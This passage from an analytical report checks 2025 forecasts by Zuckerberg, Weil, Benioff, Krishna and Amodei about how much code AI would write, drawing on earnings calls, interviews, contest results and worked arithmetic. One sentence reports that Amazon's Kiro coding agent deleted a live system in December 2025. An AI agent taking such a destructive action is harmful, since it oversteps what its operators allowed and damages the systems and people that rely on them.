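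| Date | Occasion | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Meta and others will "probably in 2025" have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 |
| 29 January 2025 | Meta's earnings call | 2025 will be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent about as able as a good mid-level engineer | End of 2025 |
| 29 April 2025 | LlamaCon, Meta's conference on its Llama models | AI will do "maybe half the development" within the next year, "probably" | 29 April 2026 |
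| April 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | AI will write most of the code for "these efforts" within 12 to 18 months | Late October 2026 |

Fortune (2025) gives the date of the Rogan interview, and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) quotes the forecast. Zuckerberg also told Rogan that the AI engineer would be expensive to run at first.

Zuckerberg was more cautious with investors 19 days later. According to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he called the AI engineer "potentially one of the most important innovations in history". But when an analyst asked about the year's products, he said he didn't expect an AI engineer in 2025 that was "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development". He expected 2025 to be a year of preparation for "a much more dramatic change in '26 and beyond". He also doubted that Meta would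 sell the AI engineer soon, because its purpose was to speed up Meta's own research and development.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, described more modest plans on the same call. Meta's coding assistant was already helping engineers write code faster, and she expected it to begin making some changes itself to automate tool updates and improve existing code. She also said Meta would keep adding technical staff in 2025.

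The same day, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg expected to reduce costs, and mentioned the AI engineer in the same sentence. But Li had forecast that expenses would grow, and that pay for new technical staff would be the second-largest reason. In March, Fore included Zuckerberg in an article under a headline warning that AI was coming for developers' jobs, although Fore wrote that dramatic change might not happen until the following year.

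Meta's workforce grew in 2025, from just over 74,000 employees at the end of 2024 to about 78,700 a year later. The later figure is calculated from the 1% fall that Meta reported for the first quarter of 2026. These totals include many people who aren't engineers, but Li said in April 2026 that technical hires had driven the past year's growth in pay.

### Which code he meant in April

At LlamaCon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said what share of his company's code was written by AI and asked for Meta's figure. Zuckerberg said he didn't have a comparable number, GeekWire reported. According to captions on a Manila Times video, he then said Meta's main focus was an AI engineer "to advance the Llama development itself", and immediately made his bet about "half the development", so he seems to have meant half of the work on Llama. He expected the share to keep increasing after that, according to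 TechRepublic's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*.

Business Today's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reported this as a forecast that AI would write 50% of Meta's code within a year. It omits "probably", "I don't know" and "maybe", and applies a remark about one project to the whole company. It also replaces "development" with "code". Developing a model also involves choosing which ideas to try, running experiments and interpreting the results, so AI could write half of the code while doing much less than half of the development.

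The "12 to 18 months" forecast changed in a similar way. In the transcript, Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Patel asked about the idea that automating software engineering and AI research would let AI improve itself very quickly. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling". He said Meta wanted one agent for coding and another for AI research, both meant to advance "Llama research specifically", not a general tool for developers. He guessed that AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts" within 12 to 18 months.

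"These efforts" can only mean the Llama research and the agents that Meta was building for it, so the forecast does not cover the code behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which is presumably far larger. Patel's title and Engadget's opening sentence both state the forecast more broadly, although Engadget explained further down that "these efforts" referred to building internal AI agents.

In one respect this was the most demanding of the four forecasts. Zuckerberg excluded autocomplete and described an agent that could take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team", which is a higher standard than a mid-level engineer would have to meet.

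### Whether he moved the goalposts

Engadget accused Zuckerberg of pushing back his timeline. By its account, he said in January that agents able to "effectively replace most human programmers" were within reach, but by April he was saying they would not arrive before mid-2026.

The charge mostly fails because the two forecasts are about different things. In January he predicted that a capable agent would exist, and in April he predicted that AI would write most of the code for a particular project. Both could come true on schedule if Meta had the agent in December 2025 and took until October 2026 to hand most of the coding over to it. Engadget interpreted "mid-level engineer" to mean replacing most human programmers, but the quotation it printed didn't include that claim.

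Zuckerberg had also told investors in January that the larger change would come in 2026 or later, which fits a window of April to October 2026. Later in the April interview, Patel reminded him that he had predicted mid-level AI engineers "by the end of the year". Zuckerberg did not withdraw or postpone the forecast, and went on to discuss what people might do with so much extra productivity.

Zuckerberg did weaken his claim in January, though. On the podcast he predicted that Meta would have an AI engineer, but on the earnings call he said only that it would become possible to build one. The weaker claim is hard to disprove, because a company that hasn't built an AI engineer can still say it could have.

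### Testing for a mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg never defined "mid-level engineer". The term usually means an engineer who can complete a defined task without close supervision.

- **Tasks.** The tester would draw them from the work that a company's mid-level engineers actually do, such as fixing a reported bug in a large codebase or adding a feature that somebody else has specified. Choosing only tasks that suit an agent would make the test too easy, and asking it to decide what the company should build would make it too hard.
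- **Supervision.** The agent should get about as much help as a person would: a description of the task, answers to a few questions and a review at the end. If an engineer has to put it back on track every 20 minutes, it is a useful tool but not a colleague.
- **Success rate.** A task counts as done if the code passes an ordinary review, enters the shared codebase and stays there. The agent should succeed about as often as mid-level engineers do on the same tasks, since they fail sometimes too.

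By December 2025, programmers could use several agents that worked roughly as Zuckerberg described, including Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro. There is much less evidence that these agents could reliably complete a mid-level engineer's usual tasks.

The Amazon and Google figures given earlier are relevant to the success rate. Amazon's developers shipped 79% of AI-generated Java upgrades unaltered in 2024, but upgrades are unusually repetitive work. In January 2026 Paige Bailey of Google said that AI generated over half of the code that engineers merged each week and did not later undo. Her figure covers only code that engineers kept, so it doesn't show how many attempts they threw away.

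The agents seem to have needed more supervision than a mid-level engineer would. Kiro deleted a live system that December, for example, although human engineers have caused outages too. A remark by Zuckerberg is stronger evidence. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said in July 2026 that agents had caught on in coding first because engineers were "more technical and willing to spend time making those agents work". If agents still needed that effort seven months after his deadline, they probably needed at least as much in December 2025.

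The January forecast therefore came true if "sort of" is read generously, to allow for an agent that handles many well-defined coding tasks but needs more supervision than a person would. No one has shown that it came true in a stricter sense. Meta does not appear to have published its agents' success rate on ordinary engineering tasks, which would settle the question.

Zuckerberg also said that "we at Meta" would have such an AI, and there is less evidence for that. The company's new AI lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta had until then been prototyping products with its older models or with other companies' models. In July he described the next version as strong at coding, and Li listed payments for other companies' AI among the reasons Meta's costs had risen. Neither said which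 models Meta's engineers had used for coding in 2025, but it seems more likely that Meta ended the year using capable agents that ran on other companies' models than that it had built a mid-level engineer on its own.

### What a 30% rise in output implies

Meta gave its most useful numbers on its January 2026 earnings call, just after the first deadline. Li said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because engineers had adopted coding agents. Output among "power users" had risen 80% in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026).

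These are results rather than targets, but Axios does not explain what Meta counted as output. If it counted code changes or lines, some of the increase could come from smaller changes or wordier code. "Power users" are also the engineers most eager to adopt a new tool, and they may have been improving faster than their colleagues anyway, so others might not gain 80% by using agents as heavily.

The two figures give a rough idea of how the gains were spread. If they cover the same year and the same people, and nobody's output fell, power users produced at most 37.5% of the original output, because an 80% rise in that share would account for the whole 30% increase. If they produced only 10%, everyone else's output must have risen by about 24%, so the gains would have reached well beyond a few enthusiasts.

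The 30% can't show whether the agents were as good as mid-level engineers. Suppose there are 100 tasks that would each take a person an eight-hour day, and that directing an agent and checking its work takes an hour per task. A person redoes every task the agent gets wrong.

person's days = 100 − tasks given to the agent + (tasks given to the agent ÷ 8) + tasks the agent fails

| Agent | Tasks given to it | Tasks it fails | Person's days | Gain in output |
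|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor agent, used for everything | 100 | 64 | 76.5 | 31% |
| Good agent, used for some tasks | 30 | 3 | 76.75 | 30% |
| Middling agent, used for everything | 100 | 40 | 52.5 | 90% |

An agent that fails nearly two thirds of the time would produce about the same gain as one that succeeds nine times out of ten but is given only 30 of the tasks. The first would clearly not qualify as a mid-level engineer, while the second might. The third agent nearly doubles output despite failing 40% of its tasks, a failure rate no manager would accept from an employee. Real work is messier, since people often repair an agent's attempt instead of starting again, but Meta's 30% is compatible with either a weak agent or a strong one.

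It also can't show what share of the code AI wrote. If engineers wrote as much as before and AI produced all of the extra 30%, AI's share would be 23% (30 of 130). AI could instead have written 90% of the code while engineers worked on specifications and reviews.

On the same January 2026 call, Zuckerberg said that 2026 would be the year when "AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work". That matches what he had told investors a year earlier and implies that he thought the dramatic change had not yet happened in 2025.

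### Targets inside Meta

AllMind's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* summarises an internal document that set these goals for different groups:

- Central product teams, last quarter of 2025: agents to assist with 55% of code changes, and 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to use general AI tools.
- Scalable ML (machine learning), February 2026: 50–80% AI-assisted code.
- Creation, first half of 2026: 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code using AI.

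These are goals, not results, and it is unknown whether the groups met them. The 55% goal applied just as Zuckerberg's first deadline arrived. A change would count toward it even if an agent had only helped, so a team could reach 55% without an agent ever completing a task alone.

The group could meet the Creation goal with AI writing much less of its code than the roughly three quarters the goal seems to imply. If all the engineers commit the same amount of code, 65% of them use AI for just over three quarters of theirs, and the others don't use it at all, AI would help write about 49% of the group's code (65% × 75%). The true share would probably be higher, since the remaining engineers would use AI for some of their code.

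Meta said it rewards employees for what they achieve with AI rather than for how much they use it. According to AllMind's summary, it is unclear whether the goals affected performance reviews. If they did, they may have encouraged needless use of agents, as Amazon's leaderboard did.

### April 2026

The deadline for the forecast about "half the development" was 29 April 2026. On Meta's earnings call that day, Zuckerberg spoke of "more and more examples" of one or two people building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months.

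Two dozen people working for two months put in more than 200 person-weeks, while two people working for one week put in two. Such cases would be a gain of about a hundredfold, compared with the 30% that Li had reported in January for the average engineer. Either they are rare, or people are overestimating how long the work would have taken the old way. Li said that engineers' output was accelerating but gave no figure.

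By then, Meta had shifted its focus from Llama to the Muse models, which its new lab was developing. It is more reasonable to apply the forecast to Muse, as Llama's replacement, than to read it literally and say it had lapsed.

Whether AI did half of Muse's development depends on what "development" includes. It is plausible that AI wrote half of the code, given that Google had announced a share of 75% for the whole company a week earlier, but it seems less likely that AI did half of all the work. When asked about AI that improves itself, Zuckerberg said that models could still learn from people, and that "at some point" they would have to improve themselves. He also thought people confused coding with self-improvement, when coding was only "one ingredient". His answers don't sound like a description of a lab where AI already did half of the development, although he wasn't asked about the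 share directly.

Li also confirmed on the call that Meta would cut staff in May, and the cuts affected about 8,000 people. She said a leaner company would move faster and help pay for its investments. When an analyst asked how much of the reduction was due to AI, she didn't give a figure and said Meta would rather use the tools to build more products. The cuts came too late to be evidence that AI replaced Meta's engineers in 2025, and Li did not say how many of the 8,000 were engineers.

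### October 2026

The deadline for Zuckerberg's last forecast, that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI research, passed in late October 2026. The July earnings call, the last before October, included no figure for AI's share of the code or for output per engineer. Zuckerberg said AI was helping teams develop products faster, and mentioned three new apps, Instants, Forum and Seller. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* (2026) noted that he hadn't specified how much AI had contributed to each app, and that Meta hadn't disclosed how it measures the quality of AI-assisted code.

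Li gave a more concrete example on that call. Meta has agents that work on its ranking systems, which decide what people see in their feeds, and she said launches from these agents had grown in the first half of the year. In the April 2025 interview, Zuckerberg had used ranking to explain why coding ability alone would not be enough. Some years earlier, Meta had tried to automate ranking experiments for its ads, using the results of all its past experiments to suggest new ones. It found its staff already had more good ideas than they could test, since each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or even millions of users. He said an AI would be useful there only once its ideas were better than the best human ones.

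Agents whose changes reach users have met at least part of that standard. Li did not say how many launches there were or how much people helped, so this is encouraging evidence of ability but not a measure of AI's share of the work.

Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as seeing "velocity across the board" when it announced its third-quarter results. He was talking about the business as a whole, so the remark doesn't show how much of the code AI was writing.

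The forecast probably came true for the research code. By then AI was writing most of the merged code at Anthropic and most of the new code at Google, which makes a much wider range of software. Meta's researchers had capable agents and good reason to use them, so it would be surprising if they were still writing most of their code by hand. But this is an inference from other companies, and Meta does not appear to have published its own figure.

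The broader version in the headlines, that AI would write most of the code across Meta by October, is harder to judge because the only evidence available for Meta's product teams is their ambitious targets for the first half of 2026. To settle either version, Meta would have to publish the share of merged lines that agents wrote, with autocomplete excluded and research code counted separately.

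## OpenAI, Salesforce and IBM: a capability claim, a hiring freeze and a low forecast

Zuckerberg predicted an AI as capable as a mid-level engineer in 2025. In March 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, went further and predicted that AI would permanently overtake human programmers that year. Marc Benioff of Salesforce had already announced a hiring freeze, which he had the power to carry out. Arvind Krishna of IBM thought AI would write far less code than others were predicting.

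### Weil's two forecasts

On the YouTube show Overpowered, co-host Varun Mayya cited Anthropic for the idea that AI would automate 99% of "functional code" by 2027 and asked Weil for a realistic timeline. Weil said he would be surprised if it took until 2027, according to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025).

He based this partly on contest rankings. Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's o1-preview had ranked about millionth among the world's competitive programmers, that o1 had reached the top 1,000, and that the forthcoming o3 was 175th. He thought that in 2025 AI would become better than humans at competitive coding "forever", "at least by competitive coding benchmarks". Two sentences later he left out that limit and said AI would get "better than humans at programming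 forever".

Weil had therefore predicted that AI would beat people at programming contests by the end of 2025 and automate 99% of functional code before 2027. The video's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted, merged these two forecasts into a prediction that coding would be "fully automated THIS YEAR". Weil also said that people would still need to understand which problems to solve and would manage "AI employees" doing much of the basic work.

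Soon afterwards, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech*, the interviewer told Altman that Amodei and Weil had both more or less predicted 99% by the end of the year. But Amodei's figure for 2025 was 90%, and the 99% attributed to Weil came from Mayya's question.

Weil's deadline for the 99% is the end of December 2026, and early that month the forecast looked very likely to fail. Google's last published figure was 75%, and Anthropic had reported more than 80% of merged lines, though both companies use AI far more than most. Weil's best defence would be that nobody has defined "functional code".

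### Contests in 2025 and 2026

In a programming contest, entrants receive short, exact problem statements and write a program for each. A computer then marks the programs by running them on test cases.

An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems in the September 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. OpenAI said the system had the same five hours and the same PDF of problems as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, found 11 of the solutions. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for the ICPC.

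Google's system solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that no human team solved. Google DeepMind (2025) noted that the best human and AI solutions together covered all 12, so people could still solve some problems that its system could not.

Some of the world's best competitive programmers, who are stronger than students, compete at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The finals have two divisions. In the algorithmic division, competitors find exact solutions to hard mathematical problems. In the heuristic division, they work on an open-ended task with no perfect answer, and the highest score wins. The AtCoder results below come from Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

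| Contest | OpenAI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic, July 2025 | Second | First |
| AtCoder algorithmic, July 2025 | Not good enough to compete | First |
| ICPC final, September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | Best team: 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic, July 2026 | First, by a wide margin | Beaten |
| AtCoder algorithmic, July 2026 | 5 of 5 problems | Nobody solved two of the five |

Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer who won the heuristic division in 2025, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's 2026 score. The organisers had chosen that year's problem to favour humans.

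Weil's contest forecast therefore came true at the ICPC, three months before his deadline. AI wasn't shown to beat the very best individuals until about seven months after it. OpenAI might have won an AtCoder rematch in December 2025, but there wasn't one. The "forever" part of his forecast looks likely to hold, since Understanding AI judged that people had probably had their last realistic chance of winning.

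### Why winning a contest is not doing the job

A contest leaves out much of what makes an engineer's job difficult. The organisers decide exactly what the program must do, whereas a customer may ask for something vague or for the wrong thing. Engineers also usually have to change a large codebase that other people wrote, without breaking the parts that work, rather than start with an empty file as contestants do.

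Mistakes also matter much less in a contest. OpenAI's system could submit eight wrong answers to the hardest ICPC problem and still get full marks for solving it, because the judge rejected each one immediately. A company may not discover a fault until customers have used the program for months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that code that passes its tests may still be incorrect, insecure or hard to maintain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Contest programs are written for a single use, so they never have to be easy to maintain.

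OpenAI's own records show that agents needed more help at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. Some of the successful tasks would have taken a person between four and eight hours, roughly the length of a contest. Over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of these. The agents were working up to a year after the ICPC final, and with newer models.

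Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that these tasks "required" a human intervention. That slightly overstates the evidence, because a researcher might step in to save time or because she has changed her mind. But the figure covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks on which agents failed despite getting help. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the results and excluded uncertain outcomes. The tasks came from AI research, and agents could do better or worse on ordinary commercial software work.

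According to The Next Web, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models could do roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks before December 2025 and roughly 80% after they improved that month. These figures are his impression rather than a measurement, and he had every reason to be generous. Even so, they imply that for most of 2025 AI could not do four fifths of an engineer's typical tasks. Weil's claim about programming as a whole was wrong for nearly all of the year he named. By the end of that year, AI had come much closer but still couldn't do everything human engineers could.

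### Altman on agents and on the 50%

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious than Weil about current coding agents. He told Stratechery in March 2025 that the big change would come with agentic coding, "which no one's doing for real yet". He attributed this to the models rather than the products built on them, and said the models needed "a little longer". He expected each engineer to do "much, much more for a while", and thought companies might at some point need fewer engineers.

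In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores public predictions, marks this one as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The verdict seems too harsh for programming. Meta reported that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and a rise that large is a material change.

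Agents reached other occupations later, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that engineers there were the first to make Codex, the company's coding agent, their main AI tool. The legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. Altman's forecast was therefore about right for software and probably too early for office work in general, though it was hard to prove wrong because he said only "might".

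When the interviewer asked what fraction of code AI was already writing, Altman replied that "in many companies, it's probably past 50% now". He gave no source for this estimate and didn't say how he was counting.

Google and Microsoft gave shares well below 50% that spring. Altman could have been right about small start-ups, or about characters typed in an editor, since Google's share was 70.6% in March 2025 excluding pasted text. But he said in his next sentence that nobody was really using coding agents yet, so any company past 50% must have got there mainly through autocomplete and code copied from chatbots, with a person choosing nearly every piece.

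### How much of OpenAI's code AI writes

OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of its own merged lines of code that AI wrote. The press most often cites 80%, a figure from a talk Brockman gave at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia in spring 2026. The Next Web took the figure to be the share of OpenAI's code written by AI.

Brockman was less specific. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that coding agents had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" during December. "Your code" most naturally means the code of any developer who uses these tools. He had also used the same two numbers, for the same month, for the share of engineering *tasks* that AI could do. AI could easily write 80% of the code while completing far fewer than 80% of the tasks, if people still had to finish or fix many of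 them. He was probably using round numbers to convey that a minor tool had become the main one, since he is unlikely to have measured both shares and found them equal.

Asked on a Farnam Street podcast how much of OpenAI's own code AI now wrote, he answered that "it's hard to know what percent is not". The Next Web thought this suited a looser meaning of the 80%, in which AI has some part in most of the work. The answer could equally mean that people write too little of the code to measure. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) adds that OpenAI makes a human responsible for all merged code, though this doesn't show who wrote it.

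OpenAI has published a much higher percentage that is easy to mistake for a share of code. *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens generated within the company each week. The total includes only text produced by OpenAI's AI tools, so the figure compares Codex with ChatGPT and excludes code that people write by hand. It also depends mostly on the heaviest users. For the average OpenAI worker, Codex's share is lower, at more than 85%.

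The company's September 2026 account of its research doesn't give the share of code written by AI either. OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster, and that by mid-August they were using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Kahn described this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran, including time spent on failed work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

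With agents running that much, AI almost certainly writes most of OpenAI's code. The company hasn't released enough information to tell whether the share is 80% or 99%.

### Salesforce's hiring freeze

Benioff was predicting his own company's decision, which should have made his forecast the easiest to check, but he worded it in several ways. In December 2024 he said Salesforce was "not adding any more software engineers next year", as Martin reported. He was less certain on another podcast, where he said the company was "seriously debating" the matter and that "maybe we aren't going to hire anybody", according to ITPro's *Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year* (2025). Cloud Wars quotes him saying firmly that "we're not going to hire any more engineers this year".

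Adding no engineers is much easier than hiring none, because a company that only replaces people who leave may still hire many. With 15,000 engineers, Salesforce would need to hire 1,500 in a year to stay level if one in ten left.

In an interview that ITPro reported, Benioff later said, "I've held my engineering headcount mostly flat this year", and put the number of engineers at about 15,000. The forecast that Salesforce would add no engineers therefore roughly came true. The stricter forecast, that it would hire none at all, probably did not, because a hiring stop should have reduced headcount as people left, unless Salesforce filled the gaps with transfers or with staff from companies it bought. Confirming this would require counts of engineers hired and departed.

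Benioff's numbers are also imprecise. In remarks quoted by Cloud Wars, he cited his head of engineering as saying that the company had "tens of thousands of engineers". Taken literally, that means at least 20,000, and a drop from that to 15,000 would not be "mostly flat". He was most likely exaggerating or counting a wider group of technical staff.

It is harder to show that AI caused the freeze. Benioff credited AI tools, including Salesforce's own Agentforce, with raising engineers' productivity by more than 30% in 2024, but he didn't explain how the company had measured this. Salesforce also had a reason unrelated to AI to stop adding engineers, since it had doubled its engineering staff in five years. In January 2023, when it cut about 7,000 jobs across the company, Benioff had admitted that it "hired too many people" during the pandemic. Salesforce might well have kept its engineering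 staff flat in 2025 without AI.

In the December interview, Benioff said he planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople and have fewer support engineers, and he thought Salesforce as a whole would probably be larger in five years. By July 2025, he was saying that AI made people much more productive but wasn't reliable enough to automate whole jobs (Kahn, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*).

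The freeze fits that view. With 30% more output per person, about 11,500 engineers could have done the work that 15,000 did before. Salesforce kept all 15,000, so if the 30% figure is right, it used the gain to build more software rather than to employ fewer engineers.

### Krishna's 20–30%

Krishna also used a figure of 30%, but drew a different conclusion about hiring. At the South by Southwest conference on 11 March 2025, he asked whether a company that could write 30% more code with the same people would write more code or less. IBM's *AI and quantum computing* (2025) quotes this as his reason for thinking that companies would not need 30% fewer programmers. Fore reported that he expected the most productive company to gain market share and then make more products.

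He seems to have treated a 30% share of code and a 30% increase in code as the same thing. If AI writes 30% of the code and people write as much as they did before, the total rises by 43%, because AI adds 30 lines for every 70 that people write. This makes his forecast a little less modest than he suggested, though it doesn't affect his argument about jobs.

Krishna predicted that "20-30% of the code could get written by AI — not 90%". He gave no date, but he was answering Amodei, who had predicted 90% within three to six months, and IBM's account presents his reply as doubt about what AI could do in six months. The fairest deadline is therefore Amodei's, 10 September 2025. Like Amodei, Krishna did not say whose code he meant.

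Google passed his 20–30% range in April 2025, six weeks after he spoke. For all the world's code, though, that range was a reasonable guess for September 2025, and probably a better one than 90%.

Krishna's explanation sounded more like a lasting limit on AI than a six-month forecast. He said there were some really simple uses for AI, but as many complicated ones "where it's going to be zero", according to The American Bazaar (2025). His claim about complicated uses now looks wrong. Brockman described an OpenAI engineer who had been unable to get AI to handle low-level systems programming, a very complicated use. By spring 2026, the engineer was giving a model the design document and letting it build and test the system.

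Measured against Google's figures, Krishna's forecast was closer than Amodei's in October 2025, when the AI-written share was nearly half. Krishna was 20 to 30 percentage points too low, and Amodei was about 40 too high. By April 2026, when Google reported 75%, Krishna's range was at least 45 points too low and Amodei's number only 15 too high. Krishna was right to doubt that the share would reach 90% as soon as Amodei predicted, but his own range was too low for Google almost as soon as he gave it.

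## Anthropic in March 2025: 90% of code in three to six months

Dario Amodei was answering a question about jobs when he gave the 90% figure that Krishna rejected. He was speaking on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, asked whether AI would let people do far more than they can now or leave everyone on the sofa, living on a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two and used programming as his example.

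He predicted that AI would write 90% of the code in three to six months, between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and immediately added that it might write essentially all of it in twelve months. Only the first forecast could be proved wrong, because the second stated just a possibility.

Amodei's only hedge on the 90% was "I think", and he didn't put a probability on either prediction. Shortly before, he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in a much larger claim, that within two to four years AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer. When he said later in the talk that "I could just be wrong", he was discussing how far AI would change society.

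### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties gain when each does the work it is relatively best at, even if one of them is better at all of it. Amodei applied the idea to people and AI. He argued that once AI wrote the code, programmers could get more done by concentrating on design and the other tasks that AI was still bad at.

How much more depends on how they spent their time before:

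output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent writing code × share of the writing that AI takes over)

Amazon's developers, for example, reported spending at most 30% of their time on coding. If AI took over 90% of that work and nobody had to check the result, they would save up to 27% of their time and could produce up to 37% more. A developer who only wrote code could produce ten times as much.

Later in the talk, Amodei gave the example of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which used to need about ten weeks to write up a clinical trial for regulators. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote practically the whole report in about ten minutes, and people then spent about three days checking it.

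Amodei expected people to lose this advantage eventually, in every industry. He preferred this to AI taking half of all jobs at random, which he considered the most divisive outcome because society would be telling half its members they were useless.

### Whose code he meant

"The code" could mean at least three things:

- all the code that people and AI write anywhere, or at least all professional code
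- the code written at Anthropic
- the code written at Anthropic and at the customers that use its models most

The transcript better supports the first reading. Froman asked about employment in general. Amodei introduced programming as "one area where AI is making the most progress", described "the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and then moved on to every industry. He did not mention Anthropic in the answer. Elsewhere in the talk, he named the company when he meant it, as he did with Novo Nordisk.

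The best evidence for a narrower reading is that Amodei began with "what we are finding". Anthropic could see its own code and had data on how customers used Claude, but it could not see the rest of the world's code. Still, a company can base a forecast about everyone on its own findings. "We" also may not have meant Anthropic, because Amodei later used it in the talk for "we, the field".

Amodei knows that large companies adopt new tools slowly. In February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that start-ups take up Claude Code many months before a large food company does, partly because the large company needs legal approval. If he had thought about this in March 2025, he can hardly have expected AI to be writing 90% of the code at banks and insurers by September. Froman didn't ask whose code Amodei meant. If he had, Amodei might well have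 narrowed the claim.

People at the time took him to mean code in general. Fore reported the forecast as 90% "of all the code produced". Krishna's estimate of 20–30% makes most sense as a reply to a claim about the whole industry, since he had no particular reason to estimate Anthropic's share.

The third reading, from Amodei's own defence of the forecast seven months later, is the weakest. If "a number of companies" is enough, he can pick the ones that passed 90%. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the firm's Winter 2025 start-ups. So some companies had probably passed 90% by about the time Amodei spoke, three months before his window opened.

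### The deadline

In the first week of September 2025, reporters at The Information checked the forecast by asking Claude about it. Claude began its answer with "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)" and called the forecast "wildly off the mark". The reporters wrote that more than six months had passed, although the six-month deadline was still a few days away.

Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into finished products. It based these estimates on industry surveys, which often ask developers to guess how much of their own code AI generates, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But they would have to be far too low for the forecast to have been right. Even Google, which was probably ahead of most companies, reported that October that AI generated only "nearly half" of its code.

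Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI start-up Julius AI, told The Information he wouldn't have been surprised if AI had written, or at least drafted, 90% of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was much lower for back-end code, which runs behind the scenes. Programmers' strong disagreement about the forecast may therefore be partly explained by the kind of code they work on. Sonwalkar was also including code that AI had only drafted, which is closer to AI-assisted code than to code AI wrote.

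Four months later, little had changed across the industry. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, put the share of code written by AI at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. He considered the forecast inaccurate for code overall but "largely true" of Anthropic itself. His evidence for Anthropic was that Claude had written almost all of one product, Claude Cowork, which does not show that it had written 90% of the company's code.

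### What Amodei said afterwards

Amodei returned to the forecast several times, and both the share and the code it covered kept changing.

| Date | Whose code | How much AI writes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "the code" | 90% within three to six months |
| September 2025 | code "written at Anthropic" | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Anthropic and "a number of companies that we work with" | 90% is "absolutely true" |
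| Moments later | "many teams" at Anthropic | 90%, but "not uniformly" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic and "many people downstream using our models" | 90% "happened, at least at some places" |

Redwood Research collected the September and October remarks. The September range was 70% to 90%, and only the top of it would meet the forecast. People write 30 of every 100 lines at the low end and 10 at the high end, a threefold difference in human work.

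In the same remark, Amodei said people thought he had been proved wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Some people had confused the share of code with the share of jobs, and Fore's article had warned that the forecast "could kill thousands of jobs". But The Information had tested his claim fairly by comparing his 90% with estimates of how much code AI wrote.

In October, Marc Benioff interviewed Amodei on stage at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Amodei recalled his forecast, acknowledged that some people thought it was wrong, and said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

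Saying that AI writes 90% of the code on several teams is a much smaller claim than saying it writes 90% of a company's code. Suppose a company has ten teams that each merge the same amount of code, and AI writes 90% of it on three teams and a third on the other seven. The chief executive could reasonably say that AI writes 90% of the code on several teams, but across the company it writes about 50%.

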